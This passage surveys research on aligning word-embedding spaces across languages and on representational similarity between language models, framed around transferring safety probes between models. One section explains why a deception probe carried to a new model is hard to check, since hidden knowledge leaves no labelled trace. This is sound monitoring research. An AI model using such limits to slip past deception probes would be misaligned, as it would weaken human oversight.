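Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) tested the assumption directly in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*. They linked each of the ten most frequent English nouns to its nearest neighbours, did the same for the German translations, and found that the two networks of links differed. They also compared ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, and the networks matched in only one sample. The test is strict because a single different link counts as a mismatch, and the mapping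 works well for Spanish even though most samples failed it.

They then ran Conneau and colleagues' method on languages the original paper had not included. For comparison, they also fitted a Procrustes map, using words spelled identically in both languages as a crude dictionary.

| Precision at 1 | No dictionary | Identically spelled words as dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% |
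| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% |
| English–Greek | 0.1% | 43.0% |
| English–Estonian | 0.0% | 31.5% |
| English–Finnish | 0.1% | 28.0% |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% |

Estonian and Finnish, which are closely related, could be matched with each other but not with English. Embeddings trained on a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words also scored 0.0% with English, so a lack of text did not explain the Finnish result.

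Differences in the training text were just as damaging. Søgaard and colleagues trained embeddings on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, with 1.1 million sentences from each. English–Spanish mapping without a dictionary worked when both languages used the same kind of text, but precision fell close to zero when they didn't. Precision at 1 also fell from 81.9% to 0.0% when they trained the Spanish vectors with CBOW, an algorithm that predicts a word from its neighbours, instead of one that predicts the neighbours from the word.

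A usable linear map existed for the three languages that scored zero, but the search had usually missed it. The crude dictionary recovered between 28% and 43% for these languages. Even without it, about one run in ten did as well as Turkish, with only the random start changed.

Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, showed this most clearly by taking language out of the problem. They trained English embeddings with five algorithms and mapped English to English. Without a dictionary, precision at 1 was at least 99.2% when both sets came from the same algorithm and exactly 0 when they came from different ones. With 5,000 known word pairs, a Procrustes map between different algorithms scored 96.7 to 99.9%. So the algorithms had produced spaces that a rotation could match almost perfectly. (Conneau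 and colleagues had reported aligning English embeddings from different algorithms, so the failure of the search probably depends on details of the set-up.)

The most alarming results don't apply to carrying probes, because anchor texts supply the matched pairs that would otherwise have to be guessed from the shape of the embeddings. The column with the crude dictionary is closer to the probe's situation, and Finnish still reached only 28% there, compared with 83% for Spanish. Some of that gap may come from the dictionary, since identical spelling is a poor guide to meaning between languages as different as English and Finnish.

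### One map or many

A single matrix applies the same linear map to the whole embedding space. In *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, Nakashole and Flauger (2018) tested whether one map suits every region by fitting separate English–German maps in different regions. They chose seven words and defined each one's neighbourhood as all words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to it. They fitted a local map to each neighbourhood and one global map to all the neighbourhoods together. The scores below are precision at 10.

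| Test words near | Map fitted near "multivitamins" | Global map | Map fitted in the same neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| multivitamins | 68.2% | 58.3% | 68.2% |
| antibiotic | 67.3% | 61.1% | 72.7% |
| disease | 59.2% | 69.3% | 73.4% |
| dinosaur | 14.7% | 63.2% | 77.1% |
| copenhagen | 31.2% | 38.5% | 67.4% |

The further a neighbourhood was from "multivitamins", the less its local map resembled the one fitted around that word. Nakashole and Flauger concluded that the true relation between the languages is not linear.

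The failure of the "multivitamins" map near "dinosaur" is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Words about supplements and nutrition vary little along the directions that distinguish one prehistoric animal from another. A map fitted on them would be poorly determined along those directions, and would do badly near "dinosaur", even if one matrix were correct everywhere. Comparing the local maps with the global map is more informative, because the global map's training data included the words each local map was trained on. In English–German, the local maps always did better. In Portuguese and Swedish, the global map was about as good in most neighbourhoods and sometimes slightly better. In all three language pairs, the local map helped most, by far, near a proper name such as "copenhagen" or "gerardo". The global map seems to have been adequate for most of the vocabulary and poor in a few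 regions.

Results like these led other researchers to try curved maps and combinations of several linear ones. According to *Understanding Linearity of Cross-Lingual Word Embedding Mappings* (2020), these beat a single linear map in many set-ups, but the single map did better in others, such as between Portuguese and English.

Language models have a similar regional problem. Sadeghi and Becker's ridge maps were much less accurate on texts about truthfulness and sentiment than on neutral text like their anchors. A map fitted on encyclopaedia sentences might likewise work well on average but badly on the harmful or deceptive text a safety probe has to classify.

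### Different languages or too little training

In most early explanations, mappings failed because of differences between the languages. Finnish uses word endings for much of what English expresses with separate words, so its words appear in different contexts. If this difference were insurmountable, no method could put Finnish and English into one space.

Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, found that joint training gave more similar embedding spaces than mapping. They tested both methods on the same collection of translated web texts. For mapping, they trained each language separately and then connected the spaces without a dictionary. For joint training, they linked each word to its translation in the matching sentence, then trained both languages together so that each word's vector was also trained to predict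 the neighbours of its translation. Finnish–English precision at 1 was 26.3% with mapping and 65.2% with joint training. For Spanish–English the two methods were nearly equal, at 65.4% and 68.7%. *Isomorphic Cross-lingual Embeddings for Low-Resource Languages* (2022) also found that joint training gave more similar spaces than mapping, and that a hybrid of the two gave the most similar spaces.

So the difference between Finnish and English can be overcome if the two sets of vectors can adapt to each other during training. The size of the Finnish gap is hard to interpret, though, because joint training used word-by-word links that the mapping did not use, and the Finnish collection was about a ninth the size of the Spanish one. Ormazabal and colleagues warned against reading the result as a general ranking, because the methods need different amounts of supervision. Joint training also doesn't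 help the owner of a probe, who has to work with two models that were already trained separately.

The amount of training text turned out to matter a lot. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) noted that the languages least like English also tend to have the smallest Wikipedias. Their 2018 paper had attributed poor alignment partly to differences between languages. If those differences were the main problem, Spanish embeddings trained on very little text should still align well with English.

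To test this, they cut the Spanish Wikipedia down to the size of the Quechua or Basque one, then also matched the articles' topics, and finally replaced inflected words with their base forms to make the grammars more alike. They fitted each map with a dictionary and scored it by mean reciprocal rank. Each test word scores 1 if the correct translation comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on, and the map's score is the average.

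| Training text | Spanish, cut to match Quechua | Quechua | Spanish, cut to match Basque | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedia | 0.572 | 0.066 | 0.757 | 0.466 |
| Random sample of equal size | 0.037 | 0.054 | 0.662 | 0.411 |
| Equal size, same topics | 0.081 | 0.060 | 0.663 | 0.420 |
| Same, with base forms only | 0.052 | 0.041 | 0.533 | 0.404 |

With samples of only about 409,000 words, Spanish was as hard to align with English as Quechua was. This shows that undertraining is enough to make a mapping fail. It doesn't show that Quechua would align well with more text, because nothing worked at that sample size.

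The Basque comparison is more useful because both languages gave reasonable scores with 14 million words. The gap between Spanish and Basque shrank from 0.291 with full Wikipedias to 0.243 with matched topics and 0.129 with words reduced to their base forms. Vulić and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to differences between the languages. But the last reduction came almost entirely from lower Spanish scores. Removing the word endings seems to have taken away something that helped Spanish.

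Their best evidence for undertraining may be a control experiment that mapped English to English. Although the two languages were identical, the score was perfect only with at least about a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rarer ones. Most Wikipedias in small languages have less text than that. Both explanations are probably partly right, with lack of text accounting for much of what people had blamed on differences between languages.

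Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *IsoVec*, intervened on the shape itself. They kept a set of English embeddings fixed and trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil embeddings with a combined loss:

*L* = (1 − β) *L*_skip-gram + β *L*_shape

The first term is the usual skip-gram loss, and the second penalises differences in shape from the English space. In the version that worked best with a dictionary, *L*_shape was the distance remaining between the words in 6,000 to 7,000 known translation pairs after the best rotation, and the non-English words in those pairs started training from the vectors of their English translations. The languages and texts were the same as in the baseline, so only the training had changed.

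With a dictionary, precision at 1 rose from 15.2% to 16.9% for Bengali, from 14.4% to 17.1% for Ukrainian, and from 11.6% to 11.8% for Tamil. The gains were larger when the English embeddings were trained on general web text with a different program, while the other languages' embeddings were trained on news. In that condition, precision for Ukrainian rose from 10.0% to 17.3% with a dictionary. Without a dictionary, precision had been 0.0% for all three languages, and a version of the loss that needed no known pairs raised it to 13.5% for Bengali, 13.1% for Ukrainian, and 6.8% for Tamil.

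This supports the view that spaces fail to match partly because of how they were trained, and that neither the language nor the text fully determines their shape. But within a language pair, the usual measures of similarity did not reliably rise with accuracy, so the extra term may have helped in some way those measures miss. Accuracy also stayed below 20% throughout, so pushing the spaces together didn't make up for having only 8 to 15 million words of training text in each of the three languages.

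### The same experiment with language models

The earlier work used tables with one fixed vector per word. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with transformers, each trained on a single language, in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. Their main set was nine small models with the same architecture and 125 million parameters each. They ran translations of the same sentences through each pair of models and compared the activations with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations and overall scale and reaches 1 when two spaces differ only in those ways.

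The average over 36 language pairs was 0.78 for correctly matched translations and 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Five larger models from different research groups, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 0.71 for matched translations and 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

Zhou and colleagues then fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and used them to look up the translations of about 1,000 others. A Procrustes map found the right sentence 88.7% of the time and an unconstrained linear map 81.4%, compared with 0.2% without a map. The unconstrained map did worse even though its squared error was lower (0.44 against 0.69). Zhou and colleagues suggest that it lowers its error by stretching some directions more than others, which changes the angles that cosine search relies on. Xing and colleagues had found in 2015 that rotations work better for words, and these results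 show the same advantage in transformer activations.

The old dispute about causes applies here too. The models became more alike as their training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes. Across the 36 pairs, similarity was also lower when the languages' syntax differed more (a rank correlation of −0.64) and when the models' average prediction loss was higher (−0.43). These correlations are less certain than they would be with 36 independent pairs, because all the pairs come from the same nine models.

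In a final experiment, the researchers tested whether the rotation could transfer a fact between models. They ran a prompt about the capital of one country through the English model, took its activations at the country's name, rotated them, and used them to replace the German model's activations for a different country. They counted a success if this raised the probability the German model gave to the capital of the English prompt's country. The replacement succeeded in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the new activations came from the German model itself. Across five target languages, the success rate was 66 to 85%, compared with 76 to 98% for replacements from within the same model. Random activations with matching statistics succeeded about half the time, as expected by chance. Raising a capital's probability is easier than changing the model's answer. Still, the rotation worked in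 the middle of these prompts even though the researchers had fitted it on the ends of ordinary sentences.

### How far the comparison holds for probes

Conditions are in several ways better for carrying a probe between models than for translating words. Matched pairs are easy to get, and large language models train on vastly more text than the Wikipedias that caused trouble, with much of that text shared between models. The combination of distant languages, little data and no dictionary that produced so many zeros is unlikely to recur. But two companies' models could still differ in training data or method, or a map could work on the anchors and fail elsewhere.

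Word translation and probe transfer also require different things of a map. To translate a word, the map has to place its vector closer to the correct word than to any of up to 200,000 others, which depends on many directions at once. A probe depends on a single direction. Accurate translation is neither necessary nor sufficient for preserving that direction, so precision at 1 can't be used to predict how accurate a transferred probe will be.

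A probe carried to another model can be checked in much the same way as a map between word embeddings. When a map sends *imperio* to "dictatorship", anyone with a dictionary can see the mistake, and a test set of 1,500 words takes little work to build. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful depends on the prompt, so the same labelled prompts can test a probe in both models.

Deception has no such dictionary. Suppose two models give the same wrong date for an event, but one is hiding the right date and the other never learned it. Their activations are a correct match for fitting the map because the text is identical, but a wrong match for testing the probe because only one model is being deceptive. To tell them apart, someone has to investigate what each model knows and why it answered as it did, which for the new model is the labelling work that carrying the probe was supposed to save.

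## Measures that predicted when word-embedding maps would fail

Researchers usually found out whether a word-embedding map had failed by checking its translations against a dictionary. From 2018, several groups looked for a measure that would show in advance whether two embedding spaces were too different to match. Two such measures tracked translation accuracy closely in early tests on eight or nine language pairs, but both did much worse in larger tests.

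### Eigenvector similarity

Checking whether two networks of neighbouring words match exactly gives only a yes or a no. Søgaard and colleagues therefore proposed a graded measure called eigenvector similarity. The name is misleading, because the measure compares eigenvalues and a higher value means the networks are *less* alike.

The calculation uses a network's Laplacian, a square matrix with one row and one column per word. Each diagonal entry is the number of links a word has. The other entries are −1 where two words are linked and 0 where they are not. A number λ is an eigenvalue of this matrix if we can give the words values, not all zero, so that for every word

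(number of links) × (own value) − (sum of the neighbours' values) = λ × (own value)

A network of *n* words has *n* eigenvalues, some of which may be equal. They depend only on the pattern of links. With the eigenvalues of the two networks sorted from largest to smallest as λ₁, λ₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, …, the measure is

Δ = Σ (λᵢ − μᵢ)²

The sum runs over the *k* largest eigenvalues, where *k* is just large enough to cover 90% of the total in one of the two networks.

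Take two networks of four words. One is a path, with the words linked in a row, and the other is a star, with one word linked to the other three. In the star, give the central word the value 3 and the others −1. For the central word, the left side is 3 × 3 − (−3) = 12, which is 4 × 3. For each outer word it is 1 × (−1) − 3 = −4, which is 4 × (−1). So 4 is an eigenvalue of the star. The full lists are:

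| Path | Star | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3.41 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

The squared differences add up to about 1.5. The 90% rule counts only the top two rows, because 3.41 and 2 make up just over 90% of the path's total of 6, so Δ is 1.34.

A large Δ rules out a match between two networks, but even a Δ of zero does not prove one, because different networks can have the same eigenvalues. For example, a triangle and a square that share one corner form a six-node network with eigenvalues 5.24, 3, 3, 2, 0.76 and 0. A network with no triangle has the same eigenvalues if two of its nodes each link to the same three others and a sixth node links to one of those three. Even a perfect match would reveal little about distances, since a link records that two words are neighbours but not how close they are.

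For each language pair, Søgaard and colleagues compared ten random ten-word networks with the networks of their translations. The difference, Δ, ranged from 2.07 for English–Spanish to 7.33 for English–Finnish. Across eight pairs, the correlation between Δ and precision at 1 had a size of 0.89. Papers usually omit the sign, which is negative because a larger difference should mean worse translation. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the size is about 0.5 to 0.98.

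The accuracies in that correlation came from maps learned without a dictionary, three of which scored almost zero. With accuracies from maps fitted on identically spelled words instead, the same eight values of Δ give a correlation of only 0.69. This number is more relevant to carrying a probe, because that also starts from matched pairs.

### Gromov–Hausdorff distance

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) used a measure based directly on distances, the Gromov–Hausdorff distance. The ordinary Hausdorff distance between two clouds of points is the largest gap between any point and its nearest point in the other cloud. The Gromov–Hausdorff distance is the smallest Hausdorff distance that any rotation or reflection can produce. It therefore measures how far the worst-placed word would be from the nearest word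 of the other language under the best Procrustes map, whether or not that nearest word is the right translation.

Computing this exactly is infeasible for thousands of words, so Patra and colleagues used a lower bound. They link every two points in a cloud that are within a distance *t* of each other, and increase *t* from zero until the points have merged into clusters and finally into a single one. They record each distance at which two clusters merge and do the same for the other cloud. They then pair the distances in the two lists so that the largest difference within any pair is as small as possible, and use that difference as the lower bound.

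For example, points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line merge at distances 1 and 2, while points at 0, 1 and 2.5 merge at 1 and 1.5, so the result is 0.5. Like Δ, this bound can be zero for spaces that differ. Three points forming a right angle with arms of length 1 and 2 merge at the same distances as the points at 0, 1 and 3, but no rotation can map one set onto the other.

Patra and colleagues computed the measure from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language, without using translations. Over nine language pairs, it correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of Conneau and colleagues' dictionary-free method, and at 0.73 to 0.76 with that of three methods that use a dictionary. The corresponding correlations for eigenvector similarity were lower, at 0.61 and 0.49 to 0.52, even though Patra and colleagues tried it with five vocabulary sizes and reported the best result.

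The strength of the correlation (0.87) depends heavily on the pairs with the smallest and largest distances. The three pairs among English, French and Spanish had distances of at most 0.24 and accuracies above 80%, while English–Korean had a distance of 0.92 and an accuracy of 5.1%. Among the five pairs in between, accuracy tended to rise with distance (a correlation of +0.43), the opposite of the overall trend. Five pairs are too few to establish a trend, but the study provides no evidence that the measure can rank moderately different languages.

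The two measures also disagreed badly about some pairs:

| Pair | Gromov–Hausdorff distance | Eigenvector similarity (higher is less alike) | Precision at 1, no dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 0.20 | 5.9 | 81.7% |
| English–Ukrainian | 0.34 | 11.7 | 29.1% |
| English–Korean | 0.92 | 6.6 | 5.1% |
| Russian–Ukrainian | 0.18 | 16.4 | no test dictionary |

Eigenvector similarity gives Korean almost the same closeness to English as Spanish, and gives Russian–Ukrainian the lowest similarity of the ten language pairs in the study. Gromov–Hausdorff distance seems to be accurate for both English–Korean and Russian–Ukrainian. There was no dictionary to check the Russian–Ukrainian map, but the learned map was almost exactly a rotation, like the English–Spanish map and unlike the English–Korean one.

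### Relational similarity

Vulić and colleagues added a simpler measure, relational similarity, which starts from a list of known translations. It is the correlation between the cosines of all pairs of English words on the list and the cosines of their translations. If the three pairs among "dog", "cat" and "car" have cosines of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3 in English, and the corresponding Spanish pairs have cosines of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.35, the correlation is almost 1. Two spaces that differ only by a rotation score exactly 1. Here too, a score of 1 doesn't guarantee that the spaces differ only by a rotation, because the correlation stays the same if all the cosines in one space shrink by the same factor.

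Vulić and colleagues did not report how well relational similarity ranks language pairs, and they warned that scores for different pairs are not directly comparable. Instead, they tracked the score within each pair as they trained Spanish, Arabic or Japanese embeddings on more text or for longer. Relational similarity and translation accuracy rose together at first, but the similarity of Spanish to English kept rising after accuracy had levelled off, so a higher score did not always mean a better map.

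### Spectral measures

In *The Secret is in the Spectra* (2020), Dubossarsky, Vulić and colleagues proposed measures based on the singular values of each centred embedding matrix. These values, σ₁ to σ_d, measure how widely the word vectors spread along perpendicular directions, from widest to narrowest. The condition number, κ = σ₁/σ_d, is the ratio of the largest to the smallest. When it is high, small errors in the vectors can greatly change a map fitted to them.

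The smallest singular values are often little more than noise, which makes κ erratic. Dubossarsky and colleagues therefore also computed an effective rank. They divided each singular value by the total to get proportions *p*ᵢ, computed the entropy *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ, and rounded *e*^*H* down to get the effective rank *r*. The effective condition number is σ₁/σᵣ. For the singular values 8, 4, 4 and 0.1, κ is 80. The entropy is 1.07 and *e*^*H* is 2.9, so the effective rank is 2 and the effective condition number is 8/4 = 2.

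The score for a language pair was the harmonic mean of the two condition numbers, 2κ₁κ₂/(κ₁ + κ₂), which lies closer to the smaller one. It measures how fragile the spaces are, not really how much they differ. Two identical spaces with condition numbers of 100 would score 100, even though a perfect map exists between them.

Their other measure, the singular value gap, does compare the spaces. If the second space has singular values τ₁ to τ_d, it is

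SVG = Σ (log σᵢ − log τᵢ)²

Two identical spaces score zero, but two spaces with different shapes can also score zero. For example, a ring of points and a cross can spread equally far along both axes.

### Which measures need translations

| Measure | Known translations | Words compared |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector similarity, as first tested | Needed | Ten networks of ten words |
| Eigenvector similarity, later version | Not needed | Often the 10,000 most frequent |
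| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | Not needed | The 5,000 most frequent |
| Relational similarity | Needed | About 1,000 translation pairs |
| Relational similarity, sorted version | Not needed | The 2,000 most frequent |
| Condition numbers and singular value gap | Not needed | Up to 200,000 |

Marchisio and colleagues' sorted version ranks each language's cosines from high to low before correlating the two lists, so words don't have to be matched with their translations.

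These measures save much work only if they need no translations, because someone who has 1,000 translation pairs can fit a map on 800 of them and measure its accuracy directly on the other 200.

### From nine language pairs to 556

Dubossarsky and colleagues ran by far the largest comparison. They collected translation accuracies for 556 language pairs from three sets of dictionaries, each with three mapping methods. They also included three measures of distance between the languages that don't use the embeddings. The ranges show the size of the correlation with accuracy across the three methods.

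| Measure | PanLex, 420 pairs | MUSE, 108 pairs | Google Translate, 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular value gap | 0.74–0.76 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.53–0.59 |
| Effective condition number | 0.70–0.79 | 0.38–0.46 | 0.56–0.75 |
| Condition number | 0.56–0.66 | 0.39–0.58 | 0.42–0.47 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | 0.41–0.46 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Eigenvector similarity | 0.49–0.53 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.33–0.36 |
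| Distance in the language family tree | 0.41–0.55 | 0.34–0.62 | 0.50–0.52 |
| Difference in syntax | 0.38–0.57 | 0.44–0.64 | 0.43–0.59 |
| Geographic distance | 0.62–0.66 | 0.35–0.57 | 0.22–0.35 |

The two older measures, which had started at 0.89 and 0.87, dropped to between 0.28 and 0.53. In the two larger collections, the physical distance between the places where people speak the languages predicted accuracy better than either of them. (For eigenvector similarity this was not an exact repeat, since the original version had used known translations.)

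The new measures did better than the older ones, but Dubossarsky and colleagues had partly tuned them to the accuracies they were trying to explain. They computed the gap from the first 40 of 300 singular values because this gave slightly better correlations, and they chose the harmonic mean over other averages for a similar reason. The tuning doesn't explain the whole advantage, since the gap computed from all 300 values also beat the older measures.

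The number of pairs also overstates the evidence. The 420 PanLex pairs come from only 29 languages, and the collection counts each pair in both directions even though the measures are the same both ways. If one language has poor embeddings, they lower the accuracy of at least 28 pairs. In a separate analysis, Dubossarsky and colleagues held one language fixed and compared only its 14 partners, which is closer to a choice someone might face. The average correlation was then about 0.55 for the singular value gap and about 0.3 for the two older measures.

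Related languages tend to have similar embeddings and to be easy to translate between, so a measure of embedding similarity might predict translation success only because it reflects relatedness. To check this, Dubossarsky and colleagues used stepwise regression, which adds a measure only if it significantly improves the prediction. For PanLex and Google Translate, the regression kept at least one spectral measure alongside the language distances, and the combined correlation reached 0.82 to 0.93, so the spectral measures do capture something beyond relatedness. The regression never selected either of the two older measures for word translation. For one method on MUSE, where most pairs include English, it kept only syntactic and geographic distance, and no measure of the embeddings.

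The regression left out the amount of training text. The embeddings came from Wikipedias that differ enormously in size, and a small Wikipedia could both distort the singular values and lower the accuracy. The singular value gap may therefore have predicted accuracy partly because it reflected the amount of training text.

### How the scores depend on dimension

A similarity score also depends on how many dimensions of each embedding space one keeps. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reduced 300-dimensional embeddings to fewer dimensions by keeping mainly the directions of largest variance. The fewer dimensions they kept, the more similar the English space became to the Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai spaces, as measured by eigenvector similarity.

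Accuracy mostly went the other way. Their method starts with 50 dimensions and uses the result to begin the next, larger stage:

| Dimensions | English–Spanish | English–Thai | English–Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63.5% | 10.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 80.3% | 19.5% | 2.6% |
| 300 | 82.4% | 21.6% | 47.6% |

This is probably because languages share their broadest distinctions and differ more in the finer ones. Discarding the finer distinctions makes the spaces easier to match but removes information needed to pick the right word. Since discarding information can raise a similarity score, scores are comparable only between spaces with the same number of dimensions.

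The higher similarity still helped in finding a map without a dictionary. When Li and colleagues started with all 300 dimensions, English–Thai scored close to zero. Søgaard and colleagues had similarly found that 40-dimensional embeddings raised the English–Finnish score from 0.1% to 15.3%, though they lowered the English–Spanish score from 81.9% to 50.3%. Similarity of shape seems to matter more for whether a search finds a roughly correct map than for how accurate that map can be.

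Preprocessing can change the scores just as much. In the Japanese embeddings that Li and colleagues used, one direction accounted for 97% of the variance, and the average cosine between pairs of words was 0.99. Removing that direction lowered the average to 0.03. Vulić and colleagues found that Gromov–Hausdorff distances were much larger when they skipped centring and rescaling, especially for rare words early in training.

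### Later tests within a language pair

Comparing Spanish with Korean is an easy test, because the two differ from English by such different amounts. Marchisio and colleagues set a harder one with the embeddings from their attempt to train spaces into similar shapes. For each of Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil they had 25 sets, from five versions of the training with five runs each, and they compared every set with English. The correlations with precision at 1 were:

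| Measure | Expected sign | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational similarity | + | −0.03 | −0.54 | −0.54 | +0.17 |
| Gromov–Hausdorff distance | − | +0.28 | −0.23 | +0.27 | +0.79 |
| Eigenvector similarity | − | +0.17 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.57 |

Within a single language, only Gromov–Hausdorff distance for Ukrainian had a correlation with translation performance that was in the expected direction and more than negligible. When the languages were combined, the correlation was strong but in the wrong direction, because the Ukrainian embeddings were further from English than the Tamil ones and still translated better. Within each language, Gromov–Hausdorff distance and eigenvector similarity were also weakly correlated with each other in the wrong direction.

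The test may understate how well the measures predict accuracy. Accuracy varied little within a language, so noise could easily hide a real relationship. Two of the five training versions were also designed to raise relational similarity, and a measure can easily stop tracking accuracy once somebody optimises for it. For Bengali, one of these versions raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.54 and reached 16.3% precision, while the most accurate version reached 16.9% with a similarity of only 0.39.

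In *GRI*, Ali, Hu and colleagues (2023) used the same languages and texts with a different training method, and the differences in accuracy were larger. Three versions of their Ukrainian embeddings had precisions of 18.8%, 21.4% and 28.0%. Relational similarity gave the correct order, but its values were nearly identical, at 0.36, 0.36 and 0.37. Eigenvector similarity, for which lower is better, was 30.6, 10.9 and 29.5, which wrongly put the middle version first by a wide margin.

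### What held up, and what simpler facts predicted

The researchers computed all of these correlations after they had the accuracies, and none set a cut-off on some language pairs and then used it to predict failures among others. A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 also leaves at least half of the variation in accuracy unexplained, so it is a weak basis for deciding whether to trust a particular map.

The singular value gap has the best record of the four kinds of measure, since its correlation stayed above 0.5 in all three collections. But only its inventors have tested it on a large scale. Marchisio and colleagues suggested trying the spectral measures on their small-data languages but did not do so. Gromov–Hausdorff distance and eigenvector similarity can probably do little more than separate very similar languages from very different ones. Relational similarity has little support as a predictor.

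The amount of text available in a language predicted mapping accuracy about as well as geometric measures did. Vulić and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the accuracy of mapping English to it. That is as high as most of the spectral correlations, though it comes from a different set of languages. In Søgaard and colleagues' experiments, cutting both Wikipedias to 1.1 million sentences was enough to lower English–Spanish precision from about 81% to 46.5%. But their results with a large Finnish corpus had shown that plenty of text doesn't guarantee an accurate mapping.

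Whether both sides used the same algorithm and the same kind of text was also informative, and it mattered even with a dictionary. These are Marchisio and colleagues' results for ordinary embeddings:

| Precision at 1, with a dictionary | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same program, both sides trained on news | 15.2% | 14.4% | 11.6% |
| Different programs, both sides trained on news | 13.6% | 11.7% | 9.4% |
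| Different programs, English trained on web text | 10.5% | 10.0% | 8.4% |

Whether even a few translations were known was probably the most useful fact. Li and colleagues found that 74 to 154 word pairs were enough for each of their distant language pairs to reach its best accuracy, including the language pairs that had scored zero without a dictionary.

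## How alike separately trained language models are inside

Carrying a probe between models with a rotation, like translating words with one, assumes that the two spaces have nearly the same shape. Since 2024, much of the research on whether separately trained networks meet this assumption has been a debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data, for different tasks, or from images instead of text. Images and text record the same world, so networks that model either one well enough should end up with similar activations. Huh and colleagues expect convergence to increase with scale, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for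 a few, and because a larger network is more likely to be able to learn the best one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more benchmark tasks had more similar internal representations. It also compared language models run on Wikipedia captions with vision models run on the matching images. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its representations resembled those of the vision models.

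Huh and colleagues describe a network by its kernel, a table of the dot products between its activations for every pair of inputs. If two models had identical kernels, their activations would differ only by a rotation or reflection. A Procrustes map fitted on enough anchors would then carry every linear probe from one model to the other without loss. But they claim only a trend toward matching kernels, and they note that different kinds of data may not contain the same information.

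### Two measures of similarity

The two usual measures need no fitted map. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the tables of dot products. Suppose we run *n* texts through both models, centre the activations, and call the resulting tables *K* and *L*. Then

CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²)

where each sum runs over all pairs of texts. This is the cosine between the two tables when we write each out as one long vector. For example, take three texts in two models with a single dimension each. If the texts lie at −1, 0 and 1 in one model and at −2, 1 and 1 in the other, the sum on top is 9 and the two below are 4 and 36, so CKA is 9/√144, or 0.75.

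The sum in the numerator also equals the sum of the squared singular values of *Y*ᵀ*X*, the matrix used to compute the Procrustes map. Squaring them gives most of the weight to the few directions along which the two models vary together most strongly.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is a local measure of how alike two models are. For each text, we list its *k* nearest neighbours in each model and compute the share that appears in both lists, then average over all texts. If, on average, three of a text's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, the score is 0.3. The score depends only on which texts are nearest, not on their exact distances.

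### How width, depth and small samples inflate CKA

Two unrelated models can have a high CKA when their activations have many more dimensions than there are texts. Unrelated activations are then almost perpendicular, so each model's table of similarities between texts has large entries on the diagonal, where a text is compared with itself, and small ones everywhere else. Two such tables look alike no matter which texts they describe.

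Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the CKA expected by chance grows roughly with a model's width divided by the number of texts. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over random pairings of the texts:

chance CKA = √(*P*₁*P*₂) / (*n* − 1)

Here *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the two models' participation ratios, which estimate how many dimensions the activations spread over. If the ratios are 100 and 400 and there are 1,001 texts, chance CKA is 0.2. Chance overlap among ten neighbours for the same texts is 10/1,000, or 0.01, regardless of the models' widths.

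Depth adds to the problem, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 32-layer models give 1,024 comparisons, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores is well above the average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each text in one model with a random text in the other, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. The value τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed becomes the new zero:

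calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

A raw CKA of 0.40 with a τ of 0.25 becomes 0.20. If the reported score is the highest over all layers, the score for each shuffle is also the highest over all layers.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

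Shi and colleagues replied that the calibration itself can remove a real trend. Chance CKA differs from layer to layer, so one layer with a high participation ratio can set the threshold for the whole model even if the real similarity is in another layer. They repeated the test within four families of language models, measuring how strongly CKA rises with model size:

| Family | Correlation with size, highest raw CKA | After calibration |
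|---|---|---|
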